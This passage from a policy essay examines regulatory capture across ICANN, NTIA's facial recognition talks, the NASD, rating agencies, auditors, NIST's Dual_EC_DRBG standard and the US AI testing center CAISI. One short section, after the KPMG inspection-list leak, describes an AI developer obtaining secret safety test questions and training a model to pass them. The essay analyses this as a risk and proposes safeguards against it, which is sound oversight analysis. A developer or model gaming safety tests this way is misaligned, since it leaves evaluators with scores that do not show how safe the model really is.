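The panel also could not order ICANN to do anything. Its decisions are binding under the bylaws, but the board may "reject compliance" with them, and the arbitrators thought this second clause had to prevail because it was more specific. They recommended that the board reconsider the price caps openly, perhaps using an expert study. ICANN commissioned one from the economist Gregory Leonard, who reported in February 2024 that .org lacked substantial and durable market power. That November the board decided not to restore the caps (ICANN, *Approved Resolutions*, 2024). By then Namecheap had filed a second case, alleging that ICANN had failed to repair the breaches (Namecheap, 2024). It also went to court,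 where a California judge ruled in 2025 that the court could not force ICANN into price talks (Murphy, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*, 2025).

An earlier case ended similarly. Verisign, which runs .com, had agreed to fund another company's bid for a new domain ending, .web, and a competitor, Afilias, complained. According to an Afilias press release, a panel declared in 2021 that ICANN had violated its bylaws by not handling the complaints fairly and transparently. Hendrix and colleagues add that the panel left ICANN to judge first whether the funding agreement was proper.

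### Whether the registries captured ICANN

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a clear statement of the public interest, and ICANN's charter documents are little help. They refer to the "global public interest", but the Namecheap panel declined to decide whether that phrase requires anything beyond fair procedure. ICANN published a more precise criterion in 2002, when it was choosing a registry for .org, that fees should be "as low as feasible" for good service. The panel held that this governed only the 2002 choice, but prices can at least be checked against it. They had not obviously violated it by the time of the hearing. ICANN told the panel that PIR had not raised its prices in six years, although even the old contract would have allowed increases of 10% a year. A cap could still have protected against price increases by a future owner, and the Ethos bid showed that this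 was a realistic concern.

Removing the caps did shift policy in the registries' favour, which at least partly meets the second part of the test. It is much less clear whether the registries deliberately caused the shift, which is the third part. They wanted it in 2018, but ICANN seems to have wanted it for longer. One of its directors testified that the board had long seen value in moving older endings to the standard contract, and that the registries had declined in 2013. ICANN also had little to gain financially. Domain Incite's *.org now has no price caps* reports that PIR would now pay a flat $25,000 a year, as other registries did, while ICANN's fee stayed at 25 cents per transaction, whatever PIR charged.

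This evidence is about as consistent with capture as with a staff that preferred uniform contracts and had stopped listening to objections. A fuller record might have settled the question, so ICANN's secrecy made it harder for critics to prove capture and for ICANN to defend itself.

ICANN's defenders can cite a good deal of evidence in its favor. The domain system has kept working through more than two decades of enormous growth. It once had three general endings, all run by one operator, and now has more than 1,200, with many operators competing for customers. The board stopped a billion-dollar sale that a large part of the nonprofit world opposed. ICANN also told the panel about earlier cases in which its board had acted on a ruling, and after the Namecheap decision it commissioned a study and took a formal vote. The panel had accepted that a proper vote in 2019 might have produced the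 same result, so the 2024 outcome does not by itself show that ICANN ignored the ruling.

This defence is weaker for people who already own a .org name. New endings help a charity choosing its first address, but they do much less for one that has printed its address on leaflets for 20 years and would lose visitors if it moved. The formal vote also came more than five years after the contract, and only because a company with lawyers had pursued the matter. In 2006, public comments had been enough to make ICANN retreat. By 2019, many more endings competed with .org, which is a reasonable ground for caring less about price caps, but the Commerce Department also no longer had a contract it could take elsewhere. We can't tell from one case which change mattered more.

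### Why the privacy groups walked out

NTIA's talks had a narrower goal, which the agency's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* describes as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for commercial facial recognition. The code would apply the principles in the White House's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. No company would have to adopt it, but the Federal Trade Commission could pursue one that promised to follow it and didn't.

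Trade associations for biometrics firms, online advertisers and software companies took part, as did the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Consumer Federation of America and other advocates. A NIST scientist and a Federal Trade Commission official gave presentations. The biometrics association brought a list of best practices as its starting text, and the ACLU brought an "ethical framework".

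After about a dozen meetings in 16 months (Mintz, 2015), the facial recognition talks were stuck on consent. The privacy groups thought that in many settings a company should need a person's permission before using facial recognition on them. They asked the industry to accept, at a minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. In a joint statement that EFF (2015) published on 16 June, the groups said industry participants would not agree even to this, or to any other concrete case in which a company should have to ask. All nine advocates who had taken part throughout then withdrew.

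The privacy groups that quit the US talks were hardly neutral, but the industry's reply did not contradict their main point. AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) quotes an industry group that still expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and control over the sharing of face data with outsiders. The group did not mention consent to being identified.

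Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown University privacy scholar who signed the statement, argued in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the associations were defending less privacy than the companies they represented already provided. Most leading companies, he said, turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it. The associations may have had to keep their least willing members happy, or companies that asked permission may have wanted to remain free to stop. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the design of the talks, because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their current or future business. If the talks failed, companies could carry on as before, which gave them the same advantage as the seven members who could block a standard in a committee of 20.

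### What the remaining parties published

The remaining participants met three more times and agreed on a text on 15 June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* uses the word "encouraged" nine times and never uses "must". It encourages companies to publish their policies, tell visitors when cameras on their premises recognise faces, and let people control the sharing of their face data with unrelated firms. It does not require consent, and voluntary enrolment is only one of several factors for a company to consider. It does not cover security uses, such as catching shoplifters. One footnote refers to "personal wellness data", which suggests someone copied the footnote from a document on another subject.

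The text also became weaker towards the end of the talks. In March, NTIA's *Discussion Draft Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) encouraged companies to provide a way to correct face data and to say whether people could request its deletion. The June text encouraged companies to give consumers a way to contact them, and to describe correction or deletion if they offered it.

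Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) argued that the recommendations were "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'" and gave individuals no real protection. The online advertisers' association replied, in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, that the talks had left its side better informed about how a young technology would have to fit consumers' expectations. That is a fair point about an early discussion, and detailed rules in 2016 might have become outdated. The biometrics association endorsed the text, as ID Tech Wire reported, and a market research association welcomed it. Such endorsements were the main visible use anyone made of the text. It did not call for any company to commit to anything, so it gave the Federal Trade Commission very little to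 enforce.

The facial recognition talks come closer than ICANN to meeting two parts of the test for capture. The benchmark was the first principle of the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, that people should have control over the personal data companies collect about them. The industry side deliberately opposed a consent rule, and that was enough to keep it out. There is an honest case against requiring consent in some settings, because a shop can't sensibly ask shoplifters for permission to recognise them. That case is much harder to make for naming strangers on the street, and Illinois law already required companies to get consent before collecting face scans.

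The claim of capture is weaker on the question of whether policy changed. There was no federal rule for the industry to weaken, and few people used the text, so it probably left the public about where it had been. The text would have done more harm if it had led Congress to delay a privacy law, but the record of the talks does not show that. The talks look more like a failed negotiation that ended with one side publishing its own position under a government agency's name.

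### Appealing and walking out

Namecheap's appeal did not restore the price caps, but it made ICANN hand over internal emails and led to a study and a formal vote. The privacy groups got much less by leaving the facial recognition talks. NTIA posted their objections on its website with the finished text, and nobody had to answer them. Their departure did take some authority away from the text. Bedoya had warned that without consumer groups the talks would be an "industry" process rather than a multi-stakeholder one, and that description seems accurate.

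Appeals favour people with money. Namecheap's took nearly three years. ICANN had to pay about $856,000 for the arbitrators and administration, but each side paid its own lawyers. A registrar with 10 million names can justify the legal fees, but a charity with one name can't and has to hope that a larger company shares its complaint. Walking out costs much less, and it won the nine groups press coverage around the world.

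ICANN and the facial recognition talks also had different power over the people affected. The people whose faces a company scans have no say in whether it adopts a voluntary code, though such a code may not seem to need an appeal process. A charity can't escape ICANN's decisions without giving up its .org address, which would mostly hurt the charity.

The walkout would have had more effect if NTIA had refused to publish a text that no consumer group supported. The companies would then have had to choose between compromising and having no text. They might well have chosen no text, since they could then have carried on as before.

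## What happened when industry-funded bodies policed their own industry?

Since the 1930s, American stockbrokers have worked under a stronger system than ICANN's or the facial recognition code. A self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by the industry, makes and enforces the industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. It can fine or expel a firm, and the agency can overrule it. Share dealers still skewed this system in their favour for years. Credit rating agencies and auditors had similar failures, though the examiners were paid in different ways.

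### How brokers came to police themselves

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-government to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade with one another away from an exchange. The dealers' own body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), followed in 1939. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, early SEC chairman William O. Douglas described the government's role as keeping a loaded "shotgun" behind the door and hoping never to use it.

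In return for this freedom, the law required the NASD's rules to protect investors and the public interest. The NASD launched the Nasdaq market in 1971, and both owned and policed it. By 1996 Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the country, with nearly 6,000 listings.

### The missing eighths

Trading on Nasdaq depended on market makers, dealers who offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is a cost to investors and income for dealers. Most prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, so competition should have kept spreads narrow, and prices ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛, should have been common.

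Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found virtually no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple. If every dealer quotes in quarters of a dollar, the spread can't fall below 25 cents, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, twice the cost at a spread of one eighth. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

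Newspapers reported on 26 and 27 May 1994 that NASDAQ market makers were avoiding odd-eighth quotes. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) showed in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. A fall in dealing costs is unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

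Other economists disputed the charge of collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that the stocks' economic characteristics explained the pattern. He pointed to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on the screen, so a dealer who offers a better price gains few extra orders. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, studied 472 stocks that moved to other exchanges, of which 239 had almost no odd-eighth quotes in the 60 days before the move. The spreads on those 239 stocks were wide but fell immediately after the move, while the other stocks' spreads changed little. This is strong evidence that high dealing costs did not cause the wide spreads, since such costs should have kept them wide after the move. It is weaker evidence against Godek's point about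 preference trading, because the move probably disrupted those arrangements too.

The SEC could go further than the economists because it had subpoenas. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped telephone calls and questioned traders under oath. The SEC's *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a)* (1996) described a convention that senior traders taught to junior ones. Dealers who broke it received harassing calls, and some colleagues refused to trade with them. The same dealers used Instinet, a private, anonymous trading system whose prices did not affect what they charged the public. There they quoted in odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85% of their quotes beat the best price on Nasdaq. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC did not claim there was one.

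### Why the NASD did not act

The NASD had known about the convention since at least June 1990, when its Trading Committee discussed it. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread would get phone calls about it. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing eighths and the peer pressure in a memo, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD still did not investigate. When the Christie and Schultz study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the finding.

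The distribution of seats explains much of this. The NASD's bylaws reserved board seats for investors and for companies that issued shares, but guaranteed member firms a majority. The committees beneath the board mattered even more. Market makers dominated the Trading Committee, which developed trading rules, and held every seat on the subcommittee that studied spreads. Local committees of member firms decided whether NASD staff could bring a disciplinary case, then judged the cases they had allowed. They also decided which firms could join. In New York, committees made up largely of people from market-making firms delayed applicants that seemed likely to use an automated small-order system that market makers disliked.

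The NASD's enforcement also favored market makers. It ran special sweeps of firms that used the small-order system heavily, but was far gentler with market makers who refused to trade at the prices they had advertised. In the four years to 1994, it brought six formal cases over such refusals against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. It brought thirteen in 1995, while the SEC was investigating.

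The NASD also owned the market it policed, which gave it a second conflict of interest. It worried that wide spreads would drive companies to list in New York, so it treated the spreads as a commercial problem and tried to coax dealers into behaving better. It even applied "customer service" to its policing, asking member firms to rate its examiners.

This case fits Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than ICANN or the plastic conduit vote does. The law stated the public interest, the NASD failed to enforce rules that served it, and dealers defended the practices that raised investors' costs. It is harder to tell whether the dealers on the Trading Committee deliberately blocked an inquiry or had followed the convention for so long that it seemed normal to them. One trader with 35 years' experience testified that the convention was older than his career. The NASD settled the case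 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC had ample power to intervene and accepted some responsibility for failing to prevent the conduct. It opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after two academics and the press had drawn attention to the pattern in price data.

### What the 1996 reforms changed

The SEC censured the NASD and made it accept reforms. The NASD had already begun some of them on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. People from outside the industry took a majority of the board's seats. The NASD put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, each with equal numbers of industry and outside directors. It also committed an extra $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff.

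The change to discipline was probably at least as important as the new board. The local committees lost their power to stop staff from bringing a case, which had given member firms a veto over their own prosecution. Professional hearing officers now presided, but industry representatives still made up most of each hearing panel, so cases were still decided with market expertise.

The SEC also proposed and soon adopted rules requiring dealers to show the public the better prices they had been quoting privately. These rules targeted the convention directly and did not depend on the NASD reforming itself.

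The NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006. The next year it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. These reforms dealt with the ownership conflict and much of the problem with seats, but the regulated firms continued to fund the regulator.

### How the SEC took more control

Until 1975, the SEC's main options against a failing self-regulatory body were to cancel its registration or write its own rules. Cancelling the NASD's registration would have left thousands of brokers without their usual overseer, so the threat wasn't very credible. In 1975, Congress let the SEC approve or review many more of these bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, and gave it more power to change the rules itself. The 1996 settlement extended this oversight. In 2024, federal judges blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

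Most recently, on 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of orders and trades that the exchanges and FINRA run jointly. According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC concluded that dividing control among 29 owners had made the system hard to administer, and its chairman said running costs had reached nearly $250 million a year. The SEC (2026) said both investors and market participants had supported more SEC control.

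The Cato Institute argues that private regulators tend to become federal administration in all but name, gradually losing the speed that justified them. The history supports the first part of this claim. But the delay over Nasdaq came from an industry committee that preferred not to investigate, and closer federal supervision would more likely have shortened it.

### Who runs and pays for FINRA now

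FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. According to its *Election Notice* (2026), FINRA reserves ten seats for industry and one for its chief executive, which leaves 11 to 14 for the public. *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026) reports that the chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James. So an industry executive chairs the board despite its public majority.

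People also move between regulators and the firms they regulate. One group of new FINRA governors included a former SEC commissioner who is now a senior executive at the brokerage Robinhood, and a former SEC official who now works for a Texas teachers' pension fund. People who leave the SEC can therefore go on to work for brokerages or for investors, and neither appointment shows undue influence.

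FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November to approve a board of 13 to 20 members on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Seven industry governors on a board of 13 could win any simple-majority vote alone, while ten on a board of 20 would need one more vote, perhaps the chief executive's.

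FINRA argues that this would bring in more expertise and a wider range of firms. It adds that it no longer owns a stock market, that professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that the SEC still supervises it. The point about staff is good because industry committees no longer have the veto that did so much damage before 1996. Selling Nasdaq is a weaker safeguard. It removed the NASD's fear of losing listings, but market makers had profited from wide spreads regardless of who owned the market, and brokers can still save money when enforcement is lax.

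FINRA's critics say its funding makes it too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), an article about proposals to copy FINRA for AI, reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaints that it favours the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, said that some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than compliance. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the warning. SLCG's clients may gain from a harsher view of brokers, but anyone can check its criteria against public records.

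Small firms make the opposite complaint. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* cites a law firm's count showing that FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, while actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103. The difference could reflect large firms' influence or more violations by small firms. An outside review commissioned by FINRA made 24 recommendations in June 2026, including senior approval for information requests and time limits on some investigations. The National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* notes that the recommendations would address many of the member firms' long-standing complaints. Such safeguards are fairer to accused firms, but they can also make guilty firms harder to investigate.

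Some members of Congress would rather transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, a consultant points out that FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year without congressional funding. The SEC lost hundreds of employees in 2025 and might struggle to replace that work. Industry funding also does less harm when payment is compulsory, because a broker can hardly leave FINRA without leaving the business, whereas a company that funds a voluntary standards body can threaten to leave. The firms still have influence as a group, especially if they also control the board.

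### When a borrower chooses its examiner: credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975 the SEC began using the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Other regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, so more institutions could buy a security if it had a high rating. Congress did not set up a formal system for registering and supervising the agencies until 2006, so regulators relied on their ratings for three decades with very little control over them.

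Investors originally paid for credit ratings, but from the 1970s the large agencies charged the borrowers. A bank packaging mortgages into securities could consult several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. Moody's earned $199 million from rating such structured products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crash. A former Moody's employee told the commission that the threat of losing business to a competitor had made the firm's judgment less independent.

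The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Fees can't explain every downgrade. The agencies' models relied heavily on years in which house prices had mostly risen, and many investors with no fee at stake made the same mistake. But the fees made the mistake costly to correct. The agencies' clients were the parties being rated, and they wanted high grades, so an agency that adopted a stricter model alone would have lost clients to its rivals.

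In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each structured security, so that the bank could not choose its own. The final law called for a study first, and the SEC never set up the board. The reforms improved supervision, but borrowers still choose and pay their raters, so the main incentive to give favorable ratings remains.

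### Why Congress took audit oversight away from auditors

Auditors, like rating agencies, collect their fees from the companies they assess. Until 2002, the American audit profession oversaw itself. Large audit firms reviewed one another, and a Public Oversight Board funded by the profession's trade association monitored the reviews. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether firms were following the rules on independence from their clients, but the section of the association that funded the board refused to pay for them.

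The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. Deloitte, a rival, gave Andersen a favourable peer review at about the time of the collapse. Each large firm knew that another would soon review its own work, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Only two members may be, or have been, certified public accountants. All five work full time and can't take pay from an audit firm, apart from fixed payments such as pensions. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies, so audit firms can no longer cancel an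 unwelcome review by refusing to fund it.

| Examiner | Who pays | Can the payer pick a milder examiner? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The brokers it supervises | No, short of leaving the business |
| Credit rating agency | The borrower it rates | Yes |
| PCAOB | Mainly the companies whose accounts the auditors check | No |

The PCAOB's design fixed problems with the overseer's funding and the control of its board, but companies still pay for their own audits. A company's independent directors now have to hire the auditor, rather than the managers whose figures are under review.

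### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and publishes many of the faults it finds. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. According to the SEC's 2019 order against the firm, in 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector who brought confidential material with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG passed later lists to the firm through another former inspector who already worked there. In 2016 KPMG staff reviewed audits on the list and improved the paperwork before the inspectors came.

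The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported a warning she or he had received about an inspection. KPMG then told the authorities, dismissed the people involved, and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests, and that some had altered the tests to lower the pass mark.

Inspecting a sample of audits works only if the firm doesn't know which audits are in it. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits and inspectors choose 50. The firm has to do all 1,000 properly unless it learns which 50 were chosen, in which case it can repair those and neglect the rest. The inspectors would then publish a good result that was accurate for the sample but gave no evidence of the quality of the other 950.

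A secret set of test questions for an AI model can leak in the same way. A developer that obtains the questions can train the model to answer them, and its score will rise even if the model is no safer on anything else. The people who wrote the questions are among those a developer would most like to hire. An independent board doesn't prevent such leaks, because the KPMG lists leaked through staff well below the PCAOB's board.

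An evaluator could let very few employees see the whole test, record who opens it, and choose the final questions at random after the developer has submitted its model. A permanent ban on taking industry jobs would probably drive away good staff in a field with few experts. A waiting period is easier to defend, and it only needs to last until the evaluator has replaced the questions the departing employee saw.

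## Can the government that creates a body also capture it?

After the scandals at the NASD and among auditors, the US government took closer control of the bodies that oversaw each industry. That remedy works only while the government shares the public's aims, and parts of a government often have narrower ones. A security agency may want to read the messages that an encryption standard should protect. Politicians in office may want test results that favor a company that supports them or embarrass one that doesn't.

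A government's power to intervene in a body it created doesn't protect the body from capture if the officials who hold that power are themselves pursuing a narrow interest. If a minister can dismiss the head of an AI testing body at any time, the minister could remove a head who goes easy on industry, but could also use that power to get a passing grade for a favoured company's model.

### How a suspect random-number generator became a standard

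The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American government communications. Its protective work gave it a formal role in NIST's work. A 2002 law makes NIST responsible for security standards for federal computer systems outside national security, and directs it to consult other agencies, including the NSA. NIST notes that American industry and other countries have widely adopted these standards, so a weakness in one can spread far beyond the US government.

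In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had contributed. Whoever chose certain constants in the generator could have kept a secret that let them predict its output and break encryption that relied on it.

Cryptographers warned of this possible backdoor while NIST and X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, were still drafting. According to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST responded by adding a method for generating different constants. But it still recommended the originals, and it required them in any product submitted for NIST validation. NIST said it went no further because the Defense Department already used the generator and NIST thought a backdoor was unlikely. It later conceded that it should have asked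 whether a standard should include anything that could contain a backdoor, rather than whether this generator contained one.

The warnings had little effect outside expert circles until September 2013, when news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. According to a timeline by the NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015), NIST advised the public that autumn to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014. By then NIST had validated more than 50 cryptographic modules that included the generator, and some versions of a code library from the security company RSA used it by default. NIST cautioned that these figures did not prove wide use, but also said that a standard can stay in working systems long after its withdrawal.

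### What the reviewers found

In 2014, seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and executives from Microsoft and Visa, examined NIST's process. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reports that they found NIST had too little in-house expertise in some areas and trusted the NSA too much. NIST's own cryptographers had concentrated on the other generators in the standard, which were closer to their specialities, so they were poorly placed to challenge the NSA on this one.

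The experts' investigation had limits. NIST had asked them to review its own process, so the NSA's conduct was outside their remit, and the NSA sent nobody to their main meeting. Although the NSA was under suspicion, it controlled part of the evidence, because it had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could read it. Some members of the Visiting Committee, however, had government status and could see the originals.

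The Visiting Committee said NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it. Shutting the NSA out would have deprived NIST of advice from people who know about attacks that nobody else has seen. To be able to judge that advice, the committee said, NIST should hire more cryptographers, involve academics and companies more, and ask for changes to the consultation requirement where it got in the way. NIST had already published a draft description of its process, its first attempt to write the process down. It also began requiring each standard to acknowledge all of the NSA's contributions. Earlier standards had sometimes left out individual NSA contributors because the NSA's clearance took too long. In February 2015 NIST (2015) reported back on the recommendations.

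An encryption standard exists to keep messages secret, so Carpenter and Moss's first condition for capture is easy to meet here. Publishing a standard with a possible backdoor, and requiring the suspect constants for validation, departed from that purpose. The evidence of the NSA's intent comes from the leaked documents, which the reviewers did not try to verify. If the news reports were right, the NSA distorted the standard by supplying text to people who trusted its expertise, much as McDonnell & Miller distorted the boiler code, and it could have done so without anyone at NIST knowing.

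Closer government control would not have prevented this, because NIST was already a government agency and was legally required to consult the NSA, which caused the problem. The outside cryptographers were the safeguard, since they had no reason to protect the NSA. But they could only warn, and NIST left the generator in its standard for seven years before telling people to stop using it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

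NIST also houses the US government's main tester of AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 NIST announced a consortium through which outsiders could help develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium grew to more than 280 organisations, including state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. It is hard to say what the consortium achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not released any records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

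In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would become the industry's main contact in the government. It would still test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also assess foreign systems. Lutnick also told it to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

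This last job can conflict with testing, because a report that an American model is dangerous would help the foreign regulators whom CAISI is supposed to resist. The NASD had a similar conflict when it policed the Nasdaq market and also wanted companies to list there.

People outside the government disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The testing supports MacKenzie's view. By May 2026 CAISI said it had completed about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to the Romanian news report *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (Jurnalul).

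On 29 May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name, as had already happened with CAISI, and gave it the new goals of AI innovation and adoption. Members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The older concerns did not disappear, since one of the six new task groups works on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative AI. NIST said it would admit new members first come, first served, which does not prevent one interest from filling most of the places.

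### How the White House tightened its hold

CAISI lost much of its independence in 2026. In April the White House asked its new director, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, to resign a few days after he started. Some officials attribute the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor left after a few months.

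On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources said the White House had ordered the removal. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

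*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November. It had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report there informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

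In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, head of a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's work on AI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that by early December officials were meeting AI companies about how to carry out September's voluntary White House accord.

Testing continued through all this. In October, Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISSI, to measure how much models help people with work that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

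### Restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

By April 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed officials and business leaders, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the model with the heads of large banks that month. President Trump's June executive order nonetheless relied on voluntary cooperation. It created a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies could share and fix software vulnerabilities. In FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Senator Mark Warner objects that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk, while Bessent defends the order as a good balance between innovation and safety.

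That same month the government took a much harder line with Anthropic, imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from its best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook, who reported this for Bloomberg in July, say both companies called the moves excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Other technology leaders complained that the reviews were ad hoc, and the administration began considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC and take advice from industry.

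The companies had a lot of money at stake, so their objection is weak evidence by itself. The government's concern was real, since a model that finds software flaws can help a foreign attacker as readily as a defender, and officials may have known of threats they could not describe in public. But a company that read the June order would have expected a voluntary process and would not have learned which results could lead to an export ban. This lack of clear notice is a fault in throughput legitimacy even if every restriction was correct.

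### How to tell control from ordinary direction

An elected government is entitled to change what a public laboratory works on. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's AI order. Lutnick announced CAISI's new purpose under his own name, and the consortium's new scope came from a recommendation in the administration's published AI Action Plan. Critics may think these changes unwise, but they are ordinary democratic direction, because voters know who made them and a later government can reverse them just as openly.

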